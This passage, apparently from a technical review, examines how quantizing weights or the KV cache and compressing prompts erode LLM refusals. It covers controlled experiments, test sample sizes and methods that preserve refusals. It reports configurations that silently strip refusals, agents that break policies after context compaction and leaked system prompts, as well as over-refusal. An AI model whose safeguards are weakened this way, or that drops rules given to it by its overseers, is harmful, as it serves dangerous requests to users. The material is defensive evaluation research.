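In the earlier example, rounding the weights 0.70, -0.33, 0.12 and 0.02 gave errors of 0.00, +0.03, -0.02 and -0.02. Kaya used errors like these to make several kinds of artificial build.

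- **Mirrored:** each error has the opposite sign, so the weights become 0.70, -0.36, 0.14 and 0.04.
- **Shuffled:** the same errors land on different weights within each block of 64.
- **Gaussian:** random noise replaces the errors, scaled so that each row of weights moves by the same total amount as under real rounding.
- **Scaled:** every error is half or twice its real size. At half size, -0.33 becomes -0.315.

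All of these builds store their weights at 16 bits. To check that the storage format made no difference, Kaya also added the unaltered rounding error to the 16-bit weights, and both of the behaviour shifts seen in the 4-bit build reappeared at nearly the same size. The table gives the shifts for these two cases in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, fixed opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
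|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Mirrored | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | -17.8 |

The shuffled and Gaussian builds shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and -1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both compatible with zero. If any disturbance of this size had the same effect, they should have moved the same way as the real build. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift. The mirrored results are not significant by themselves, but each differs clearly from the real build's. Enlarging the real error increased the shift roughly linearly. The direction of the shift therefore depends on which weights went up and which went down, and can't be predicted from the size of the error alone.

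It doesn't follow that rounding is worse than random noise. Three of Llama-3.2-3B's six random builds also changed its compliance by 6 points or more, with intervals that exclude zero, though not all in the same direction. The real builds moved further than any of the random ones, but Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shown a shift, which makes the real error look unusual. A random error might also produce a straight line if mirrored and scaled, which Kaya didn't test. The three shuffled versions for Llama-3.2-3B averaged about half the real shift, so the model's fragility may explain part of that shift.

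In the half-size build of Llama-3.2-3B, predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, and Kaya thinks a perplexity check would probably miss the difference. But the model's jailbreak compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

Kaya also measured how far each build moved the activations along the refusal direction, as a possible warning sign. Kadadekar had checked only where that direction pointed. The real rounding error moved both models the expected way, Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal and Llama-3.2-3B slightly towards it. But one of the Gaussian builds moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations nearly as far without making the model more compliant, so this measurement can't replace a refusal test either.

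### Other ways of making a 4-bit build

The popular Q4_K_M format didn't significantly change either model's compliance. Compliance fell by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B with a fixed opening and rose by 2.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, while 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels changed, respectively. Llama's 95% interval reaches +6.0 points, so a moderate increase remains possible. The extra bits in Q4_K_M alone don't explain this result, because an mlx-lm build with the same 5.00 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B's compliance, by 4.1 points.

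MXFP4, another 4-bit format, worsened text prediction the most in all three models. It left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour with a fixed opening almost unchanged but cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift and left Llama-3.2-3B within about a point of the original. Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same Llama model, however, had lost more than 20 points of refusals on other prompts. This gap adds to the suspicion that something besides AWQ's rounding caused the loss in that audit.

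Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken and predicted text so badly that Kaya excluded it from the analysis. A basic quality check is still worth running first, since it can catch a failed conversion before anyone spends time on a refusal test.

### Sampling at higher temperatures

Most chat services pick each token at random according to its probability, instead of using greedy decoding. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, and higher values give more varied replies.

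*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine chat models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on how stable individual decisions were. At a temperature of 1, the rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0%, though average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

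Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts that got more than one label across the five replies rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. For Gemma-3-12B it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. Some of this variation came from the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0, 154 prompts each produced five identical replies, but the judge gave those replies different labels on 9 of the prompts. A tester can avoid this by judging each distinct reply once and reusing the label.

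Sampling can also hide what quantization does to individual replies. When Kaya sampled at a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%.

A sensible re-test therefore uses the temperature that users will get and collects several replies per prompt from both builds, because a single reply from each is weak evidence about any particular prompt. Repeated attempts also matter for misuse. Larsen estimated that, for prompts where a model complied at least once, a user would typically need two tries to get a compliant reply.

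### How many prompts a re-test needs

The number of prompts depends mainly on the churn and on the smallest shift worth detecting. Write c for the churn and d for the shift, both as fractions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96√c + 0.84√(c − d²))² / d²

prompts. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give this formula for quantization tests in a slightly different form. With 10% churn and a 5-point shift, c is 0.10 and d is 0.05, which gives about 310 prompts. The last column below is for the equivalence test and assumes that the two builds truly have the same rate.

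| Churn | Prompts to detect a 5-point shift | Prompts to detect a 2-point shift | Prompts to show equivalence within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 980 | 170 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,960 | 345 |
| 20% | 625 | 3,920 | 685 |

The number of prompts needed doubles if the churn doubles, and roughly quadruples if the shift to be detected is halved. Singh's planning formula gives only about 250 prompts for an equivalence test at 10% churn. With that many, two equal builds would pass about 60% of the time, because the interval has to fit within the margin on both sides.

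At the 18% churn that Kaya found with a fixed opening, 562 prompts are just enough to detect a 5-point shift. HEx-PHI's 330 prompts would be enough to detect a shift of about 6.5 points. Kaya's check on the first 150 prompts was too imprecise to show whether one of the artificial builds matched the real one, so Kaya had to repeat it on the full set.

Giving both builds the same prompts greatly reduces the number of questions needed. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that paired tests typically needed less than half as many questions as unpaired ones. Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the number further by dropping questions whose score never changes when the original model answers them several times with some randomness. That is riskier for safety tests because it would remove requests that the original always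 refused, and a badly damaged build might start complying with them.

Testers need a different calculation for very rare failures. Suppose a build refuses all of 3,000 harmful requests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about that level. A service that receives a million such requests could still produce up to about 1,000 harmful replies.

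This bound applies only to the kind of requests tested, so testing 3,000 plainly worded requests gives little evidence about jailbreaks. The trials also have to be independent. If the system uses greedy decoding and reproduces its outputs exactly, sending one prompt 3,000 times counts as a single trial.

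## Compressing the KV cache while the weights stay the same

An operator can also change a model's behaviour by rounding the values in its KV cache, which leaves the weights unchanged. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, this takes one setting at launch. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* lists the options.

### How a rounded cache changes attention

For each new token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query and multiplies it with the stored key of each earlier token to get a score. The layer converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to average the stored values. An error in an earlier token's key therefore changes that token's share of the average, and an error in its value changes what it contributes.

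Suppose a key consists of 14.0, 0.6, -0.4 and -1.0. Each position in this list is called a channel. The numbers span 15, and 4 bits allow 16 levels, so the steps are 1.0 wide and the software stores 14, 1, 0 and -1. If the query is 3 in the second channel and 0 elsewhere, the score rises from 1.8 to 3.0. If the only other token in the cache also scores 1.8, the first token's share of the attention goes from 50% to 77%. At 8 bits the steps are about 0.06 wide, and the share would stay within about 2 points of 50%. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant, which this example leaves out.)

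As with weights, one large number, here the 14.0, stretches the scale for the rest. Real models have such outlier channels. The rounding errors also spread, because later layers compute their own keys and values from the altered output, and the software rounds those too. The errors have passed through every layer by the time the model picks the first token of its reply, and refusal depends heavily on that token.

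### Refusals in eleven models

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache, usually with one scale per token in each layer. Their 1,894 prompts came from five sets, including the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench. The judge model's labels matched human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

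The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that eight of the models refused, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Refused, 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Perplexity, 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 44,985 | 69,767 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 | 6.86 | 7.50 | 62.12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 93.5 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 5.54 | 6.60 | 27.41 |
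| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 16.9 | 5.30 | 5.45 | 6.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 | 5.22 | 5.37 | 7.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 | 6.43 | 7.18 | 30.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 | 7.73 | 7.85 | 11.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 | 3.71 | 4.09 | 13.47 |

The precision at which refusals collapse depends on the model. On a smaller prompt set, Qwen-2.5-7B at 6 bits complied with 17 of the 48 prompts it had originally refused, while Gemma-2-9B's refusals didn't collapse until 2 bits. At 8 bits, no model's AdvBench refusal rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B was the only one of the eleven models whose refusal rate changed by more than five points on either AdvBench or HarmBench.

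Xu and colleagues call the collapse silent because perplexity does not reveal it. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which at 4 bits "loses 15.2% of its refusals" while its perplexity rises by only 3%. But this figure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, and the model as a whole did not become more compliant. Of the 328 requests that it refused at 16 bits, it complied with 50 at 4 bits, and the refusal rates imply that about 44 others changed the other way. In the terms used for Kaya's tests, that is a churn of 18% and a paired shift of about one point, which could easily be chance.

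When refusal rates really did collapse, perplexity usually rose sharply too. It rose about fivefold for Phi and ninefold for DeepSeek at 3 bits, and from 6.52 to 1,803 for Qwen-2.5-7B at 6 bits. The best evidence for the paper's claim is Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits, whose refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by 26%. Perplexity is also a poor guide to the kind of damage. At 3 bits, Llama's perplexity rose almost fivefold and the model refused slightly more harmful requests, but it also refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.6%.

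The Qwen-2.5-7B result at 4 bits is odd. A model with a perplexity of 45,000 can hardly produce English, and the judge recorded this one as refusing 97.2% of harmless prompts while complying with most harmful ones. Two human labellers, told to count garbled replies as refusals, still came within a point of the judge's figure for lost refusals. This configuration is badly broken, but it's hard to say how much usable harmful advice the model gave.

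### Why some models fail earlier

Xu and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on which channels carry refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on very few directions in activation space. Perplexity, by contrast, reflects everything the model does. If the channels that matter for refusal hold small numbers, a shared scale stretched by an outlier erases them, and giving each channel its own scale should help a lot. If refusal sits in the outlier channels, the shared scale already fits them and separate scales add little.

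The argument has a simple formula. Rounding error grows with the range a scale has to cover, so separate scales reduce the average squared error in the refusal channels by the fraction

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²,

where R_c is the range of each refusal channel and R is the widest range in the layer. If the refusal channels span 2 and the widest spans 20, separate scales remove 99% of the error. If the refusal channels are as wide as the widest, they remove none.

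The paper has weaker support for its claim that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the model as a whole. That range depends on an unmeasured assumption that the refusal directions carry between a hundredth and a thousandth of the average signal strength. The paper's own proof shows that using few directions makes refusal fragile only if the signal in them is also weak. There is some direct evidence for the general idea, but from only two models. Rounding error pointed 8.2 times as strongly along the refusal direction in the model that separate scales helped little as in the model that they helped a lot.

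Qwen-2.5-7B may lose refusals for a reason that isn't specific to refusal. When Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, doing so to the first layer alone eliminated 33 of 48 refusals. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, found that the first layer was also the weak spot on maths problems. An 8-bit cache cut the model's score to 1.5%, and keeping only the first layer at 16 bits brought it back to 72.0%. Zhang traces the large values in some of that layer's channels to a constant offset that the model adds to its keys. A fault that damages arithmetic as well as refusal would show up in an ordinary quality test.

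### A diagnostic and a repair

Xu and colleagues turned their theory into a procedure that takes about 35 GPU-minutes per model.

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, on at least 50 prompts, and find the layer that costs the most refusals.
2. Count how many layers cause substantial losses by themselves.
3. At the worst layer, compare one shared scale with a separate scale per channel, on 20 prompts. The score is the share of lost refusals that separate scales prevent. For Gemma-2-9B it was 100%, and for Qwen-2.5-7B it was 54.5%.
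4. If the score is low, keep the worst layers at 16 bits. If it is high and few layers are involved, give every 64 channels their own scale. Other cases call for a combination.

The table shows the effect on AdvBench. "Lost" is the percentage of the original's refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model and cache | Repair | Extra cache memory | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | first two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3 | 1.9 |
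| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | scale per 64 channels | 3% | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | scale per 64 channels | 3% | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | scale per 64 channels | 3% | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The repairs clearly work, and choosing the right one matters. Separate scales for every 64 channels left Qwen-2.5-7B's losses at 88.2%, while protecting Gemma's first two layers left its losses at 79.2%. The diagnostic is less precise than its reported record of correct predictions for every model suggests. Gemma's worst layer flipped only about three refusals, so its perfect score means that those flips fell to zero. The rule in the paper's main text calls for a combination of repairs at Yi's score of 50%, but the results list only the separate scales. With KIVI, a published method that rounds keys per channel, DeepSeek recovered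 just 22% of its lost refusals at 2 bits despite a score of 87.5%. The procedure is a quick way to pick a repair to try first, but the operator still has to run the refusal test on the repaired configuration.

### Compressing the prompt

Operators can also save memory by shortening what goes into the cache. One method uses an encoder, a separate model that turns a long text into a short series of vectors, which the chat model processes in place of the original tokens. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) put entire user requests through two such encoders, ICAE and ARC. The table gives the refusal rates on 156 harmful prompts.

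| Chat model | Encoder | Plain text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Training rewards the encoders for preserving a text's meaning, but not for triggering refusals. In the two models with ICAE, harmful prompts normally push the activations towards refusal, but they did not do so after compression.

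To correct this, Nguyen and Lin compressed each training prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a note that it violates the AI's safety guidelines. The average difference between the two compressed versions gives a steering vector, which they add to the compressed request in proportion to a small classifier's estimate that the request is unsafe. At the highest strength, Mistral's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 16.5% to 57.5%, the same as its rate on plain text. On AdvBench it rose from 20.4% to 81.2%, compared with 62.7% on plain text. The correction therefore restores refusals but may not restore the model's original decisions about which requests to refuse. It acts partly as a new filter, so it would need its own tests.

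This experiment differs considerably from normal use, because encoder systems usually compress long documents and leave the user's request as text, and because the models are small and fairly old. Agents more often use compaction, in which a model replaces a long conversation with a written summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that agents never broke a policy that was in their full context, but broke it in 30% of cases after one compaction. The violation rate after compaction was 0% when the summary still contained the policy and 38% when it didn't. Quality scores can also fail to reveal lost rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction, while the task scores of models with long context windows barely changed.

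Some serving systems delete cache entries instead of rounding them. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that deletion removes some instructions more than others, so models ignore the most affected instructions and may reveal a confidential system prompt.

### The cache precisions that operators use

The most dramatic results come from caches stored at 2 and 3 bits, which operators have good reason to avoid. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques compared several cache precisions in vLLM on models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights. Variants with 3-bit keys lost up to 20 points of accuracy on hard maths and coding tasks, and the researchers consider them poor candidates for production. They recommend 4 bits only where memory is tight, and call 8-bit FP8 the best default for rounding the cache.

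Rounding the KV cache is still optional. In AWS's vLLM documentation for its own chips, the default is "auto", which keeps the model's own number format. But Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, judge FP8 ready to be the starting point for many long-context deployments. They based this on reasoning and retrieval tests and did not measure refusals.

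There is little evidence on how an FP8 cache affects refusals. Xu and colleagues served Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM and gave it 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with the usual FP8 format, e4m3, and 69 with e5m2, which stores each number less precisely. Other models would probably do better, because this is the one with the weak first layer. The simulated 8-bit results for the other ten models are reassuring, but they don't replace a test of FP8 itself on the large models that companies now serve.

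Four-bit caches may also become more common. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, existing 4-bit caches save memory but run more slowly than FP8. Zhang's 4-bit code runs the attention step 1.10 to 1.48 times as fast as the best FP8 code, which removes a reason to stay at 8 bits. His accuracy tests rule out losses larger than about 3.5 points on five models, but he did not test refusals.

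### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

A file's hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Matching hashes show that the operator loaded the tested weights. But the hashes would also have matched for Qwen-2.5-7B with each of these caches, whether it refused 99 of 100 harmful requests or 69. A safety result therefore applies to the combination of weights and settings tested, and the tester has to record both.

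The record needs the cache's exact format, not just "8-bit", as well as any layers left at 16 bits, any method that deletes or summarises context, and the source of the scales. vLLM can set all scales to 1, calculate them from sample text, or estimate them from random tokens as the server starts. With random tokens, two launches of the same command could get different scales unless the tokens are the same each time.

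The software version belongs there too. Kübler and colleagues found that vLLM's FP8 code on Hopper GPUs was too imprecise when adding up long sums. In a test of finding a fact hidden in a 128,000-token text, accuracy was 91% with a 16-bit cache and 13% with an FP8 cache. A fix raised the FP8 figure to 89% without changing the weights or the cache format.

Zhang reports that vLLM uses its fastest FP8 code on Hopper only if a network check to an Nvidia server succeeds, and otherwise switches to different code without an error message. Even a complete launch command therefore may not show which code ran, so the operator has to log that separately.

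## Quantization methods designed to keep refusals

The compression methods described so far don't account for refusals, so someone has to test afterwards whether the model still refuses. Several research groups have tried to build safety into the compression process. They report good scores, but some of those scores don't measure refusals, and some of the resulting models behave quite differently from the original model.

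### What the ordinary objective leaves out

GPTQ chooses rounded weights Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. If a method also rounds the activations, the error is ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖², where Q is rounding. Both formulas sum the squared errors across all of a layer's outputs, so an error that affects refusal counts no more than any other error of the same size.

Suppose that one of a layer's outputs helps determine whether the model writes "I cannot" or "Sure", and another helps determine whether it writes a comma or a dash. One way of rounding the weights causes an error of 0.2 in the refusal output and none in the punctuation output, for a total squared error of 0.04. Another causes no error in the refusal output and an error of 0.3 in the punctuation output, for a total of 0.09. Minimizing total squared error selects the first rounding, which disturbs refusal.

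The calibration data adds to the problem because a common choice, WikiText-2, consists of Wikipedia articles and contains hardly any requests that a model would refuse. The total error can therefore be small even if the model handles such requests badly. This would fit the builds in Kadadekar's audit that kept their quality scores while their refusal rates fell by over 20 points.

### Pushing the build away from the base model

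*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different objective. Its method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ, first called Alignment-Aware Quantization), compares the build with both the original model and the base model, the version before instruction and safety training.

CAQ generalises the scaling that AWQ uses. For any invertible matrix T, WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X), so the choice of T makes no difference before rounding, but it changes the rounding errors. CAQ looks for the T that minimises

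L = KL(p_original ‖ p_build) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_build).

Each p is a model's probabilities for the next token, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far q is from p and is 0 when they are identical. The KL term for the original brings the build closer to the original, using only the 500 tokens to which the original gives the highest probabilities. The KL term for the base model has a minus sign, so it moves the build away from the base model, using the 500 tokens on which the original and the base model differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

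For example, suppose a reply can begin only with a refusal or with "Sure". The original model refuses with probability 0.90 and the base model with probability 0.20.

| Build's probability of refusing | Distance from original | Distance from base model | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.83 | -0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.36 | -1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.19 | -2.24 |

A build that refuses too rarely gets a worse loss than an exact copy, as intended, but one that refuses more often than the original gets a better loss. The loss therefore isn't lowest when the build matches the original, so over-refusal is an obvious risk. It is unclear how far the build can overshoot, since T can only change the rounding errors.

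The method needs the base model and 128 passages from WikiText-2, but no harmful prompts. Wee and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it makes the method easy to use. But the push then acts on whatever distinguishes the two models on Wikipedia text, which may have little to do with refusing, so experiments are needed to show whether the method helps keep refusals.

### Results on a multiple-choice test

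The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SafetyBench. All quantized builds use 4 bits for both weights and activations, which is much harsher than rounding only the weights. SpinQuant and OSTQuant also choose a transformation before rounding, but without the push away from the base model.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
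| Base model, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| SpinQuant | 54.9 | 48.2 | 65.6 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| CAQ | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

The GPTQ builds are broken, with perplexities from 61 to over 5,000, so the fair comparison for CAQ is OSTQuant, which it builds on. CAQ takes about 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

Wee and colleagues also tested several objectives within the same framework on Llama-3.1-8B. Minimising the squared error gave the smallest output error but the lowest safety score, 57.2, which supports their argument that a small error is not enough to preserve safety. The evidence for their own loss is weaker, because they used SafetyBench scores on this same model to compare values of α and numbers of tokens. The score was 58.1 with α at 0.5 instead of 0.75, and 57.4 with 50 tokens instead of 500. On the other two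 models in the table, CAQ beat OSTQuant by only 0.8 and 0.3 points.

SafetyBench also doesn't measure refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues removed a Llama model's refusals, and it scored as well on SafetyBench as before. For actual harmful requests, Wee and colleagues report AdvBench results for one model, Qwen2-7B, and CAQ did best on it. They haven't yet tested CAQ with weight-only rounding, which most people who run a model at home use.

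### Patching a model after quantization

*Q-resafe*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, trains the quantized model to behave like the original again. For each training prompt, both models write a reply. The method marks the original's reply as the better one, without checking whether either is safe, and trains the quantized model with direct preference optimization, a standard way of learning from such pairs. The loss for one pair is

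−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where y⁺ is the original's reply, y⁻ is the quantized model's reply, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model gives a reply during and before patching. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely relative to the other one. By default, the method changes only the 60% of weights that it scores as most important for safety, and it rounds the changes to the build's own format.

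Chen and colleagues compared it with three 4-bit methods that also train the model on sample text. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that succeeded, so lower is better. Before quantization, the rate was 0.3% for the 16-bit Llama-2-7B and 9.2% for Gemma-7B.

| Method | Llama, harmless sample text | Llama, ten harmful examples | Gemma, harmless sample text | Gemma, ten harmful examples |
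|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5 | 77.4 | 25.3 | 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 71.2 | 20.7 | 52.9 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 85.3 | 39.4 | 61.3 |
| Q-resafe | 1.8 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 10.4 |

The results with harmless text are more convincing, because those prompts came from a different dataset from the test. The ten harmful examples and the test both came from AdvBench. Rounding also can't have caused all the damage. When Chen and colleagues trained the 16-bit Llama on the ten harmful examples, it complied with 50.0% of the requests without any rounding.

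Most of the repair seems to come from training on the pairs of replies. On a QLoRA build, ordinary preference training reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2, so choosing which weights to change mainly saves time.

One comparison in the paper, 42.4% for the 4-bit Llama against 0.3% for the original, exaggerates the damage from AWQ. The higher figure comes from an attack that varies the sampling settings, and under that attack the original was already at 25.1%. Q-resafe brought the AWQ model back to 25.0% by keeping the important weights at 16 bits, in this case without training.

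### Repairing a fine-tuned model while rounding it

Companies often fine-tune a chat model by training it further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to repair this damage, which is a different problem from the loss of refusals through rounding.

They start with the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer, they fit a linear classifier that separates the activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones, with over 90% accuracy. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with a loss that depends on the prompt:

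- **Harmless prompt:** the usual squared error, ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖², where h is the layer's input and ĥ its rounded version.
- **Harmful prompt:** λ log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the classifier's score for the rounded activations and λ sets the weight of this part. At s = −2, on the harmless side, the logarithm is 2.13. At s = 2 it is 0.13.

The loss keeps harmless prompts where they were and moves harmful ones back to the side where the model used to classify them as harmful. The calibration set has 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

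Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that was 10% harmful, then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. The rate of harmful replies on AdvBench fell from 44.2% to 8.7% for Llama-2-7B, from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The harmful calibration prompts came from a different dataset, BeaverTails, so AdvBench is a reasonable test of new prompts.

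The method works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the Llama model gave harmful replies to 13.6% of requests. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rate was 2.9%, but accuracy had dropped to 28.4% and the replies had become less coherent. Tan and colleagues rightly call that low rate meaningless. A model too degraded to write useful answers can't write harmful ones either, so a harmful-reply rate should be reported with a test of answer quality.

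### Keeping important weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, leave the most safety-relevant weights unrounded. They score each weight w by

score(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_general(w).

I_safe is the average squared gradient of the model's loss on AdvBench, which is large if a small change to the weight strongly affects that loss. I_general is the same quantity on ordinary text, and β is 1 in the main tests. A weight scores high if it matters for harmful requests but little for ordinary text. Al Hakim and colleagues add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

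They tested the builds on other prompts, including MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
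| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Ordinary rounding did more damage outside English. With GPTQ, Llama lost 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic, while Qwen lost 0.1, 6.8 and 9.1, respectively. A developer who repeats only the English tests could miss most of this damage.

The gains from protecting weights must come from something other than preserving the original model's behaviour. The original Llama gave safe replies to 15.2% of the Korean requests and the protected build to 66.1%, although 60% of the build's weights are identical to the original's and the rest are rounded copies. The gain may be a real improvement, but the build could also have become more likely to refuse any request in Korean. Only a test with harmless Korean requests would distinguish the two.

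The method also uses a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the other 40% at 4 bits averages 11.2 bits per weight, more than an 8-bit build uses. Two of Al Hakim and colleagues' three 8-bit builds of Llama stayed within 4 points of the original in all three languages, and the third lost 5.4 points in Arabic. Protecting only 20% of the weights makes more sense. The average is then 6.4 bits, and 6.7% of replies on HEx-PHI were harmful, compared with 7.3% at 60% protection and 9.7% for the original. However, accuracy on SafetyBench fell by 2.7 points.

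### Over-refusal and independent tests

A build made to score well on safety still needs an independent test on prompts that were not used to make it or choose its settings. Kaya's paired design suits this if the prompts include both harmless and harmful requests. The test would then detect a repair that makes the model much stricter, which would look like a success if only the rate of harmful replies were measured.

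None of the three groups (Wee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues) measured over-refusal, which even ordinary rounding can change a lot. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered them by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average across all the models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%. There is more reason to check over-refusal in each build when the quantization method pushes a model towards refusing.

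The results also come from a narrow range of models. The largest model Wee and colleagues tested has 13 billion weights, and the other three groups' main results are for models with 7 to 9 billion. All of these are older chat models that answer directly. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so rounding errors have many more tokens in which to change the outcome. These experiments don't show whether the repairs work on reasoning models.

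There has been little independent replication of these methods. Al Hakim and colleagues reimplemented Q-resafe's weight scoring, but not its preference training, and compared that scoring with their own on Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that theirs works better, but the results on harmful requests were mixed. With 20% of the weights protected, Q-resafe's scoring gave fewer harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer prompts (3.4% against 4.8% for theirs) but more on HEx-PHI (9.3% against 6.7%), where the difference was fewer than ten prompts.

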